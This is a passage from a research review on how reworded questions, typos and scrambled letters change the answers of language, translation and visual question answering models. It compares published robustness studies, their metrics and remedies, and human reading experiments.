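The average accuracy is thus the average height of the curve $S$. A curve that falls steadily passes through its average height halfway along, at $t = 0.5$, so a system whose verdicts vary on 2% of the pairs could get the same 50% as one whose verdicts vary on 40%. A more informative figure from the study is that systems got 97% of a pair's variants right when they classified the original pair correctly.

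The two language models' scores fell more steeply than the specialised systems' scores as the required share rose. But the language models were also less accurate on ordinary test pairs, in some cases by 20%, so their results are a poor guide to how stronger models would perform.

*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test in which a language model rewords the hypothesis, and the paraphrase passes only if the entailment system itself finds that the old and new hypotheses entail each other. If the system's verdict on the premise and hypothesis then changes, it has contradicted its own judgment that the two hypotheses are equivalent, so the change is hard to blame on the paraphrase. Srikanth and colleagues consider such a check too strict because it excludes many of the more demanding paraphrases.

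*NLI under the Microscope* (2025) splits each hypothesis into separate claims. Large language models' verdicts on these claims were often inconsistent with their verdicts on the whole hypothesis. GPT-4o was the most consistent model, though not the most accurate.

### Reworded questions in other text tasks

Basic paraphrases usually change a strong current language model's overall score by a few points at most, but they still change some individual answers. Paraphrases designed to cause errors change more answers.

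Paraphrasing lowers accuracy most in small models. According to *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing school science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models chose at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions when the wording varied.

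The effect also depends on the kind of rewording. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) compares synonyms with changes in grammar on 23 models. For Mistral Large, synonyms shifted the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 9.4 points, and grammatical changes shifted it by only 2.0. In the SICK test, by contrast, structural paraphrases did more damage than word substitutions. The large amount of text used to train a language model probably includes many examples of most sentence structures. But exam questions contain technical terms, and replacing one with a synonym can easily change the question's meaning.

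Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on facts and mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that were too similar to the original or seemed to change its meaning. Faghih and colleagues switched off the random element in the models' answers, so that any change had to come from the wording. These are results for three of the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems:

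| Test and model | Accuracy, original wording | Change in accuracy by majority vote | Original result differs from majority | At least two different results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B | 16.9% | 0.0 | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | −2.8 | 13.7% | 25.8% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | −1.2 | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 1.7B | 83.1% | −1.7 | 11.4% | 31.7% |
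| GSM8K, Qwen3 32B | 94.2% | −1.9 | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | −0.4 | 3.1% | 15.1% |

The majority vote is the most frequent answer across all wordings of a question. In the first row, it is correct exactly as often as the answer to the original wording, but the two differ on 23.1% of the questions. Larger models and models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were more consistent, but no model was fully consistent.

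Some of the instability is less serious than the percentages make it look. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Qwen3 1.7B's original result differed from the majority on 21.8% of the questions, although it answered only about 1% correctly. Nearly all of these differences must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

Faulty paraphrases may explain part of the rest. Averaged over all wordings, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for each of the 13 models, whether it started at 63% or at 95%. If brittleness were the main cause, the drop should vary more across such different models. A few paraphrases that garble the problem would lower every model's accuracy by about the same amount. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases they checked kept the question's meaning, so a few per cent may well be faulty. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter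 checking did not change their conclusions.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) tests what models choose to protect first, for example a dog or a watercolour when both are out in the rain. Across 262 reworded prompts, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living being first, though individual choices may have changed without altering this overall rate.

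Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write paraphrases that cause factual errors. During training, a paraphrase earned no reward if another language model judged that it changed the meaning, or if a small question-answering model still answered correctly. The paraphrases also caused errors in models that weren't used in the training. GPT-5 missed 6% to 10% of the questions it had originally answered correctly when given one paraphrase of each, depending on the dataset, and 15% to 26% when given five paraphrases and counted as wrong if it missed any of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 37% to 46% and 74% to 86%.

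The training favoured wordings that cause errors, but it also favoured changes of meaning that the judge missed, because a model that correctly answers the changed question can be marked wrong. Yu and colleagues validated the judgments further but acknowledge that the judge's mistakes may affect the results. Still, GPT-5 was far more stable than the weaker models on the same kind of paraphrase.

Training on such paraphrases helps. Yu and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B on their paraphrases and tested it on up to eight versions of each question. The share of questions it answered correctly in every version rose from 6.1% to 16.9%. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the test paraphrases instead, the share rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, so the model had not just adapted to one program's style. The share it answered correctly in at least one version fell slightly in both cases, so the training made the model's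 existing knowledge more reliable without adding to it.

Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase each question before answering it, a remedy that needs no training. Six of seven models gave more correct answers on SimpleQA, but mostly because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of the questions, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. For GPT-4.1, correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and wrong ones stayed at about 50%.

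## Do reworded questions change the answers of visual question answering systems?

Rewording a question often changes a visual question answering system's answer, even when the meaning stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues found four simple replacement rules that together changed more than 10% of one system's correct answers to wrong ones. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested four systems on several wordings of each question. The best system was right about 65% of the time, but it got all four wordings right on only 40% of the questions. Later vision-language models are more accurate but still change many of their answers when a question is reworded.

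### Searching for a paraphrase that changes the answer

Ribeiro and colleagues tested a system built for Visual7W, a dataset in which the system picks one of four answers to a question about an image. Their program uses only the system's answers, never its weights. For each question that the system answers correctly, the program does the following:

1. It produces candidate paraphrases by back-translation through Portuguese and French.
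2. It scores how close each candidate is in meaning to the original question.
3. It gives the candidates to the system until one of them changes the answer or the scores fall below a threshold.

The score in step 2 relies on $P(x'|x)$, the probability that the translation models turn question $x$ into $x'$ on the way there and back. This probability is not comparable between questions, because a question with many good paraphrases spreads its probability over all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide it by the probability of getting the original question back:

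$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(x'|x)}{P(x|x)}\right)$$

Suppose two different questions each have a paraphrase with a probability of 0.01. If the first question comes back unchanged with a probability of 0.02, its paraphrase scores 0.5. If the second comes back unchanged with a probability of 0.2, its paraphrase scores 0.05.

To set the threshold, Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers judge a sample of candidates and chose the value that best separated good paraphrases from bad ones. This threshold was 0.0008, so a candidate can pass even if it is 1,000 times less probable than the original question.

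The system correctly answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?", but answered "green" to "What colour is the tray?" and "Which color is the tray?". It also answered "green" to "How color is tray?", an ungrammatical question which shows that the program that rewords the questions produces some bad candidates.

People are about as good as the program at finding valid paraphrases that change the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues gave crowd workers 100 questions that the system had answered correctly and ten attempts at each. The workers succeeded in 34% of cases and the program in 36%. When workers instead picked the best of the program's top five candidates, the rate rose to 45%. The program mostly made small changes, such as replacing "kind" with "sort". People rewrote more freely, for example changing "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?"

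### From single failures to rules

Ribeiro and colleagues turned the failures into search-and-replace rules because developers don't have time to read thousands of them. The program finds the shortest text that differs between the original question and the paraphrase. For example, "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?" give the rule "What → Which". But this rule would also turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", so the program generates narrower versions that include a neighbouring word or its part of speech, such as "What color → Which color" and "What NOUN → Which NOUN". It then discards any rule for which fewer than 90% of the altered questions count as paraphrases.

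Many of the remaining rules overlap. To choose a set $R$ of at most $B$ rules, the program tries to maximise

$$\sum_{x} \max_{r \in R}\ S(x, r(x)) \cdot \text{SEA}(x, r(x))$$

where $r(x)$ is question $x$ after rule $r$, and SEA is 1 if $r(x)$ counts as a paraphrase and changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum inside the sum, each question counts only once, however many rules make the system fail on it.

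Comparing all possible sets would take too long, so the program uses a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the rule that raises the total most. Suppose three rules have equal similarity scores, and one breaks 40 questions, another breaks 35 of the same questions and the third breaks 20 different ones. The algorithm picks the rule with 40 and then the one with 20. Its total is always at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

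Only these four rules won the approval of at least 20 of the 26 experts who reviewed the program's rules:

| Rule | Reworded question | Answer before | Answer after | Correct answers turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What" before a noun becomes "Which" | Which color is the jet? | Gray | White | 3.9% |
| Contraction after "what" or "who" | Who's holding the baby? | Woman | Man | 3.3% |
| "color" becomes "colour" | What colour is the tray? | Pink | Green | 2.2% |
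| Contraction after "where" or "how" | Where's the jet? | Sky | Airport | 2.1% |

The percentages are shares of all correct answers, so the failure rate among questions containing the word "color" must be well above 2.2%.

The training data explain at least two of the rules. Every training question began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How", so none began with "Which". Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that "colour" changed answers because Americans wrote most of the questions. A word missing from the training questions is as new to the system as a typo, even if every English speaker knows it.

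### Experts against the program

The 26 experts had graduate-level training in machine learning or language processing. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know whether the experts could have found these weaknesses on their own, so first had each of them write up to ten rules. The rules were meant to turn as many correct answers as possible into wrong ones without changing the meaning of the questions. An interface immediately showed the experts how many answers became wrong under each rule. They then reviewed 20 of the program's rules and kept those they thought preserved the meaning.

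The rules the experts wrote changed 3.0% of the correct answers to wrong ones, while the program's rules that they accepted changed 14.2%. The experts spent an average of 16.9 minutes writing rules and 10.1 minutes reviewing the program's.

However, the experts accepted an average of only 8.69 of the 20 rules that had passed the automatic check. One rule they rejected changes "on" to "in", and another turns "Where are the water bottles?" into "Where is the water bottles?". The program is therefore good at proposing rules, but its check lets through too many bad ones, so its results would be misleading without human review.

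### Retraining on the rules

Ribeiro and colleagues then applied the four rules in the table to the training questions and retrained the system on both the original and altered questions. Retraining reduced the share of correct answers that the rules turned wrong from 12.6% to 1.4%. The error rate on unaltered questions rose from 44.4% to 45.7%, a difference small enough to be random variation between training runs.

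This repair works because the system now trains on questions with "which", "colour" and contractions. The retraining gives it no practice with other unfamiliar wordings, such as "What is the blue van's location?". The test used the same four rules as the retraining, so it cannot show whether the system got better at handling rewording in general. The experiment with template paraphrases in textual entailment had the same limitation.

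### Four wordings of each question

Shah and colleagues tested human rewordings on a much larger scale. They took 40,504 questions from VQA v2.0, a standard dataset with open-ended answers, and had crowd workers write three rewordings of each. The workers saw the original question and its correct answer. Other workers checked the rewordings and rejected 1,320 of about 121,500 for bad grammar or a different meaning. The resulting test set is called VQA-Rephrasings.

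To measure consistency, Shah and colleagues proposed a consensus score. For a question with a set $Q$ of $n$ wordings, they look at every subset of $k$ wordings and compute the share of subsets in which the system answers all $k$ correctly:

$$CS(k) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{Q' \subset Q,\ |Q'| = k} S(Q')$$

Here $S(Q')$ is 1 if every answer in the subset is correct and 0 otherwise. This $S$ is unrelated to the similarity score above. If a system gets three of the four wordings right, $CS(1)$ is 75%, $CS(2)$ is 50%, $CS(3)$ is 25% and $CS(4)$ is 0%. An answer counts as correct if at least one of the ten people who originally answered the question gave it, which is more lenient than the usual accuracy measure.

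The four systems had done well on the standard test. BUTD won the yearly competition on this task in 2017, a group of Pythia models won in 2018, and BAN had the highest published accuracy of any single model trained without extra data.

| System | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, rewordings | $CS(1)$ | $CS(4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 59.08 | 46.87 | 56.68 | 32.76 |
| BUTD | 61.51 | 51.22 | 60.55 | 34.47 |
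| Pythia | 64.08 | 54.20 | 63.43 | 39.49 |
| BAN | 64.97 | 55.87 | 64.88 | 39.87 |

Rewording lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points. BAN's $CS(1)$ was about 65% and its $CS(4)$ was 40%. $CS(4)$ would also have been about 65% if wording made no difference to BAN's answers, and 18% if BAN had an independent 65% chance of answering each wording correctly, so the actual figure is about halfway between. Nearly two fifths of BAN's correct answers were to questions that it got wrong in at least one other wording.

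The published scores must contain some errors, though. With four wordings per question, the formula implies that $CS(2) - CS(4)$ is at least twice $CS(3) - CS(4)$. For BAN, $CS(2) - CS(4)$ is 13.2 points, but twice $CS(3) - CS(4)$ is 15.2. The scores of MUTAN and Pythia break the rule too. A one-point error in BAN's $CS(3)$ would explain its discrepancy, so the large drop from $CS(1)$ to $CS(4)$ is probably real, but differences of a point or two between systems mean little.

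Some of the rewordings are also loose. One original question was whether a harbour caters to "luxury yachts or fishing boats". A worker changed this to "What type of boats are mainly in the harbour?", which no longer gives the system the two options.

### Cycle-consistency training

Shah and colleagues also developed a training method that needs no human rewordings. It adds a second network that writes questions. For each training example, with image $I$, question $Q$ and correct answer $A$, training works as follows:

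1. The answering network answers $Q$. Call its answer $A'$.
2. The question-writing network receives $A'$ and the parts of the image that the answering network relied on, and writes a question $Q'$.
3. The answering network answers $Q'$. Call this answer $A''$.

If $Q'$ is a good rewording of $Q$, both answers should be correct. Training therefore minimises the sum

$$L = L_F(A, A') + \lambda_G L_G(Q, Q') + \lambda_C L_{\text{cycle}}(A, A'')$$

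where $L_F$ and $L_{\text{cycle}}$ grow as the two answers get worse, and $L_G$ grows as the new question departs from the original. The weights $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_C$ were 1 and 0.5.

The question-writing network sometimes produces nonsense, so the method uses $Q'$ only if the answering network answers it correctly or if its vector is very similar to that of $Q$. Without this filter, training lowered BUTD's accuracy on the standard validation questions from 65.05% to 60.84%. With the filter, accuracy rose to 65.53%. The method also leaves out the last term of the sum for the first 5,500 training steps, because two untrained networks could learn to agree on meaningless questions.

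Cycle-consistency training raised $CS(4)$ by 8.08 points for BUTD, 4.81 for Pythia and 8.31 for BAN. (The paper's text gives 8.08 as Pythia's gain, but its results table lists that figure for BUTD.) These gains are better evidence of general robustness than the repair by Ribeiro and colleagues, because the systems were not trained on the human rewordings used in the test.

Accuracy on the rewordings rose much less, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The training evidently added few correct answers and mostly concentrated correct answers on the same questions. Even after the training, BAN answered only 48% of the questions correctly in all four wordings.

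### Synonyms and opposites

When people reword a question, they often change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a failure. Whitehead, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering*, therefore changed only one word or phrase at a time. They took the replacements from large dictionaries of synonyms, paraphrases and opposites, and excluded words outside the systems' vocabulary, so a completely unknown word cannot be the cause of a failure in this test.

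Averaged over four systems, synonyms such as "automobile" for "car" lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Replacing longer phrases, such as "participating in" with "taking part in", lowered it by only 0.9 points. Whitehead and colleagues suggest that the longer phrases mostly connect other words and that the systems may ignore them, whereas a synonym often replaces the name of the thing the question is about.

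Replacing a word with its opposite lowered accuracy much more. If the answer to "Is the window open?" is "yes", the answer to "Is the window closed?" should be "no". This change tests for overstability, because the system has to change its answer. BAN answered 86.0% of such questions correctly in their original form and 73.9% with the opposite word.

To make systems more consistent, Whitehead and colleagues used networks that break a question into steps, such as finding a television and then looking behind it. During training, they penalised the network for using different steps for two related questions. The share of question pairs with two correct answers rose by about six points on their own test, for instance from 68.8% to 74.4% for a network called XNM. On VQA-Rephrasings, where people reworded questions more freely than the single replacements used in training, the same method raised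 XNM's consensus score by only 0.4 points.

Whitehead and colleagues trained all their systems without large-scale pre-training, in which a network first learns from a large general collection of images and text. Pre-trained systems already had the highest scores on standard tests by then and soon became the norm.

### Vision-language models

Most researchers now use vision-language models that combine an image encoder with a large language model for this task. The language model is trained on far more text than the question sets of 2018 contained, so words like "which" and "colour" are no longer rare in the training data, but rewording a question still changes many answers.

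In *MM-R³*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of rewording from random variation in a model's answers. They had GPT-3.5 write three rewordings of each question, and they also asked each model the identical question four times. They then compared how often pairs of answers agreed in meaning for reworded and identical questions, as measured by an automatic similarity score.

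| Model | Agreement, same question repeated | Agreement, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 100.00% | 48.15% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 93.25% | 55.34% |
| Gemini | 86.75% | 58.26% |
| GPT-4V | 76.09% | 55.26% |
| GPT-4o | 85.42% | 60.87% |

Rewording lowered GPT-4o's agreement by about 25 points beyond the random variation. People judged that 93% of a sample of 300 rewordings kept the original meaning, so some were faulty. Others invited a literal reply. When a question about the material of some vessels became "Can you identify the material from which the vessels in the picture were made?", some models answered "yes", which is unhelpful but not a mistake about the picture.

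Chou and colleagues also added a small network to BLIP-2 and LLaVA 1.5M and trained it on other reworded questions. This raised agreement by about ten points for both models, but accuracy hardly changed.

Questions with only a few possible answers avoid the problem of comparing free text. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that require different answers, so a model cannot do well by ignoring the image. A language model wrote ten rewordings of each question, and the researchers turned off randomness in the tested model's answers. The model gave the same answer to every wording for 67% of the items. For one of the others, it answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?".

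The model got 85% of the stable items right, compared with 79% of all items, which implies about 66% for the unstable ones. Guessing would often give 50% on these questions, so the unstable answers were more often guesses or close to guesses.

Shifting, cropping or rotating the picture slightly affected answers much as rewording did. Moving the butterfly picture by two pixels also changed the answer to "no". Rosenfeld and colleagues found that items whose answers were unstable under these image changes tended to be unstable under rewording too, and that the model's confidence accounted for most of this link. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from the model's general uncertainty about the item rather than a specific weakness in language.

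Very simple questions are more stable. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), a study of images that conflict with what a model would expect, tested eight ways of asking for an object's colour. Averaged over three models, all eight wordings gave the same result in 81.7% of cases. Larger models were not always more stable. Qwen2-VL-72B gave its original result on 93% of the rewordings, and InternVL-26B on 80%.

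Narrow training can bring back the problem Ribeiro and colleagues found with "Which". *Geo3DVQA* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about aerial photographs, all written from fixed templates. When GPT-4 reworded the test questions, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points, though it remained well above the untuned model's.

Some apparent failures come from the scoring. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several versions of the instruction given with each question. On TextVQA, a test about text in photographs, Qwen2.5-VL scored 25.8% with one short instruction and more than 83% with most of the others. With the short instruction, the model wrote long answers that the scoring method did not accept.

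It is unclear whether anyone has published a comparable rewording test on the flagship models of 2026. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the figures they report for these two models cover only changes to the image.

### Medical images, and answers that ignore them

Some of the most detailed recent tests concern medicine, where two doctors may phrase the same question differently. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) collects 26,850 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, with nearly 93,000 paraphrases written by GPT-4. GPT-5-mini checked the paraphrases and kept only those it classified as having the same answer as the original for every possible X-ray.

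On X-rays from a Boston hospital, the share of changed answers ranged from 6.7% for Google's MedGemma-4B to 36.8% for RadFM, excluding versions that the researchers trained further. It is unclear what these rates count, because the paper defines them as the share of questions for which any paraphrase changes the answer, but its results table labels them as rates per paraphrase.

GPT-5-mini changed 19.3% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8%. These two rates cover only the 500 questions on which the tested models had been least consistent, so they are weak evidence about ordinary questions and are not comparable with the other rates.

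How often the answers changed depended heavily on the kind of rewording. Replacing a medical term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed 6% to 8% of answers. Rephrasing "Is there X?" as "Is there any sign of X?" or "Can X be identified?" changed 25% to 35%. A careful reader may take "any sign of" to suggest a lower standard of proof, so some of these different answers are easier to defend than those that followed a synonym replacement.

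Sadanandan and Behzadan also replaced the X-rays with plain grey images. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma-27B gave the same answer as before in 85.0% of cases, and the smaller MedGemma-4B in 66.4%. Rewording these questions changed 9.4% of the larger model's answers and 18.2% of the smaller model's. Sadanandan and Behzadan infer that a model may be consistent under rewording partly because it ignores the image.

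This is plausible, but there is little evidence for a general trade-off. A third model, CheXagent, kept 71.2% of its answers without the X-ray but also changed the most answers when questions were reworded (28.1%). Across all the Boston questions, MedGemma-4B was more consistent than MedGemma-27B.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems, one of which received only the text, on questions about microscope images of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions had no measurable effect on accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of the answers. The most stable system was SlideChat, a model made for such images. In a separate test, SlideChat answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with the image and 74.4% without it. Its base language model answered only 43.5% correctly without the image, so SlideChat had apparently learned regularities in the questions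 and answers during its further training.

A model trained only to be consistent can learn to give the same answer to every question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that this happened when MedGemma-4B was trained to give the same answer to paraphrased questions. Rewarding correct answers as well as consistent ones prevented it.

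Sadanandan and Behzadan had more success when they further trained only a few of MedGemma-4B's middle layers. The share of changed answers fell from 6.7% to 4.2% on the Boston X-rays and from 13.1% to 7.5% on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, and accuracy rose on both. Training all the layers lowered the share on the Boston X-rays even more, to 3.3%, but accuracy on the Spanish ones was only 40.0%, compared with 82.1% after the limited training.

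## Do the altered sentences keep their meaning, and do people handle them better?

Tests with typos and paraphrases rely on two assumptions, that the altered sentence keeps its meaning and that a competent reader can still understand it. The first often fails when a program is allowed to change words freely, but it holds much better for swapped letters and for paraphrases that people have checked. The second has good support for swapped inner letters, which slow readers down but rarely stop them from understanding. Support is weaker for replaced letters and almost absent for fully scrambled words. Nobody appears to have measured how consistently one person judges entailment when the wording changes.

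### Alterations that change the meaning

A program that searches only for the largest drop in translation quality can produce one by changing the sentence's meaning. If it turns "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly", a correct translation has to change too. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) use this example in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* to argue that an attack succeeds only if it destroys more meaning in the output than in the input.

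Their formula combines three similarity scores between 0 and 1. Let $m$ be the similarity of the altered source sentence to the original one. Let $a$ be the similarity to the reference of the system's translation before the alteration, and $b$ the same similarity after it. The relative loss in the output is

$$d = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

and the success of the attack is

$$\mathcal{S} = m + d$$

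The attack counts as successful if $\mathcal{S}$ is greater than 1, which means the loss in the output, $d$, is greater than the loss in the source, $1 - m$.

People are the best judges of similarity, so Michel and colleagues had raters score sentence pairs from 0 (completely different, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, and both sentences are well formed). A harmless typo should get a 4, which means that the meaning is essentially equal but some expressions are unnatural. Because such ratings are slow and expensive, the researchers also tested how well three automatic measures matched them: BLEU; METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms and word stems; and chrF, which compares short sequences of characters. chrF correlated best with the ratings, at 0.59 on French sentences and 0.50 on English ones. BLEU's correlations were 0.42 and 0.36.

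They then ran three attacks on systems that translate French, German and Czech into English. Each attack replaced up to three words per sentence, and used the network's weights to choose the replacements likely to do the most damage. In the French for "Why do this?", the unrestricted attack replaced "Pourquoi" ("why") with "construisant" ("building"). A second attack could use only the ten words with the most similar vectors, and chose "interrogez" ("interrogate"). A third could only swap inner letters, which gave "Puorquoi". These are the average results for a French-to-English Transformer with subword units:

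| Attack | Similarity of the altered source | Relative loss in the translation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 72.7% | 25.3% | 0.98 |
| Words with similar vectors | 76.5% | 18.6% | 0.95 |
| Swapped letters | 88.0% | 17.9% | 1.06 |

The unrestricted attack damages the translation the most, but it fails the test because it damages the source slightly more than the translation. Michel and colleagues tried twelve combinations of language, network and input unit. Swapping letters averaged above 1 in all twelve, unrestricted replacement averaged barely above 1 in one, and replacing words with ones that have similar vectors never averaged above 1.

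These scores depend on chrF, which measures shared letters and not meaning. A French reader would have no trouble with "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969" ("It was in July 1969"), but its chrF similarity to the correct sentence is only 54%. One system translated it as "This is. in 1969", which loses the month, but the translation's chrF score did not drop, and Michel and colleagues list this as an unsuccessful attack. Since every misplaced letter lowers the chrF score even when the meaning is clear, sentences with swapped letters probably pass the test by a wider margin than the scores suggest. chrF would be a poor measure for paraphrases, because a good paraphrase may share few letters with the original, so studies of rewording still need people to check the meaning. The experts who reviewed Ribeiro and colleagues' replacement rules rejected more than half of those that had passed an automatic check.

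Changes of meaning also undermine the usual remedy, which is to train the system on altered sentences. When Michel and colleagues trained a French-to-English system only on sentences from the unrestricted attack, its BLEU score on ordinary text fell from 35.3 to 34.0, and swapped letters did slightly more damage than before. They suspect that many of the altered sentences no longer matched their translations. Training only on sentences with swapped letters left the BLEU score unchanged and cut the loss caused by such swaps from 23.6% to 15.7%.

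Even scrambling a word's inner letters can turn it into another word, as with "form" and "from." Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, proposes that this seldom matters in English, because few words can be confused this way and those that can tend to appear in very different contexts. Consistent with this, a version of BERT trained on scrambled Wikipedia text lost less performance than expected.

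### Counting the worst of several paraphrases

A worst-case failure rate, which counts an example as broken if any of its paraphrases causes an error, can be high even for a fairly stable system. If each of $k$ paraphrases independently causes an error with probability $p$, the share of broken examples is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a system has an independent 4% chance of failing on each of ten paraphrases, it has a 34% chance of failing on at least one. Iyyer and colleagues reported a rate of 33.8% for ten template paraphrases on SICK. Their result could therefore come from a system that fails on only one paraphrase in 25.

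It is also compatible with a much worse system, because failures cluster on difficult pairs. The table shows how much this matters when the average failure rate per paraphrase stays at 4%:

| How the failures are distributed | Broken by at least one of ten |
|---|---|
| Never two failures on the same example | 40% |
| Independent, with the same risk everywhere | 34% |
| A 40% risk on a tenth of the examples and none on the rest | 10% |
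| All ten paraphrases of an example fail, or none do | 4% |

A worst-case rate of 33.8% over ten paraphrases means that the average rate per paraphrase is between 3.4% and 33.8%, and nobody can narrow this range without the individual results. Yu and colleagues' test of GPT-5 suggests that real failures cluster quite strongly on the same questions. GPT-5 missed 6% to 10% of the questions with one paraphrase. If the failures were independent, it would have missed 27% to 41% with five, but it missed 15% to 26%.

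Bad paraphrases add up in the same way. Crowd workers judged that about 18% of Iyyer and colleagues' generated sentences were not paraphrases at all. At that rate, a set of ten has an 87% chance of containing at least one bad paraphrase, if the faults are independent. Many faulty paraphrases don't change the correct label, but under the worst-case rule, any one of the ten that does can count against the system.

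The worst case is still the right figure when somebody can keep trying, as when a spammer rewords a message until it passes a filter. It also suits a system that receives the same question in many wordings, if a single wrong answer would do serious harm. For a user who types a question once, the average rate per paraphrase is the relevant figure. Both can be calculated from the same outputs, so a paper can easily report both. Shah and colleagues come close to this with their consensus scores for different numbers of wordings.

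Any comparison has to score people and the model by the same rule. In Jia and Liang's reading test, people's score dropped by almost ten points when only the worst of their answers counted. The comparison also favors people when a program searches only for sentences that confuse the model. People would do better on those sentences even if they and the model made equally many mistakes overall.

### What happens when people read scrambled words

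Belinkov and Bisk introduce their translation tests with the popular text about a Cambridge study of scrambled words and cite research on reading to show that people cope well. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, point out that the Cambridge study never existed and report a real experiment. They tracked the eye movements of thirty Durham University students reading eighty sentences. The altered sentences had two neighbouring letters swapped in every content word of more than four letters, which was about 40% of all words.

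| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Slower by | Eye fixations per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | problem | 255 | | 10.4 |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% | 11.4 |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% | 12.6 |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 13.0 |

The students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, although half said they did not understand a few words. Rayner and colleagues expect readers to have more difficulty if every word has a swap.

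Belinkov and Bisk quote only the 11%, the mildest of the three results. They also write that there seems to be no evidence that the first and last letters must stay in place for comprehension, which is defensible if read literally. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) reports two similar experiments with forty people each, half of them over 65. Participants answered 94% and 96% of the comprehension questions correctly, and the position of the swap made no difference. In the first experiment, they also reread the sentences and circled every word they could not understand. Thirty-one of the forty circled no word with swapped letters, and nobody circled more than two. They did circle nine out of ten random strings such as "eoynam", so they were taking the task seriously.

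But the outer letters do have a special role in reading. Swaps at the beginning of words slowed Rayner's students more than three times as much as swaps inside them. Warrington and colleagues found the same order in both age groups, with swaps at the beginning the most disruptive, followed by swaps at the end and then swaps inside. They also describe an experiment by Johnson and Eisler, who filled the spaces between words with # signs. The last letter then lost its advantage over the inner letters, but the first letter kept its advantage. Apparently the last letter matters because the space beside it makes it easier to see, while the first matters for recognising the word.

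All these experiments used single swaps of neighbouring letters, which resemble the mildest of Belinkov and Bisk's four kinds of synthetic noise, so they provide little evidence about how people read thoroughly shuffled words. A web page about the popular text by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge gives an alternative opening, "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery", which keeps every first and last letter in place but is much harder to read. The original text became famous partly because its scrambles happened to be easy to read. Fully scrambled words, such as "iones" for "noise", are probably harder still, so a system that fails on a text made of them has not clearly done worse than a person would.

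Replaced letters also trouble people more than swapped ones. Rayner and colleagues summarise a 1975 experiment in which reading took twice as long when similar-looking letters replaced inner ones ("pncblem" for "problem"), three times as long with dissimilar inner letters ("prkylem"), and four times as long with dissimilar letters at the beginning ("fyoblem"). Comprehension suffered in every condition except with similar inner letters. Most of these examples replace two letters, so a single wrong key should do less harm. Still, the same kind of error seems to be worse for people and systems. In German, all three of Belinkov and Bisk's systems scored lower with one keyboard typo per word than with one swap.

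For swapped inner letters, these results are good evidence that people read misspelt text better than the translation systems of 2017 did. Readers understood nearly as much as before and read about a tenth more slowly, while charCNN's BLEU score in French fell by three quarters. The experiments are not closely matched, since Belinkov and Bisk altered more words and, as they acknowledge, most of the psychology research concerns English. But the gap is so large that these differences are unlikely to account for it.

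### People and models on the same misspelt text

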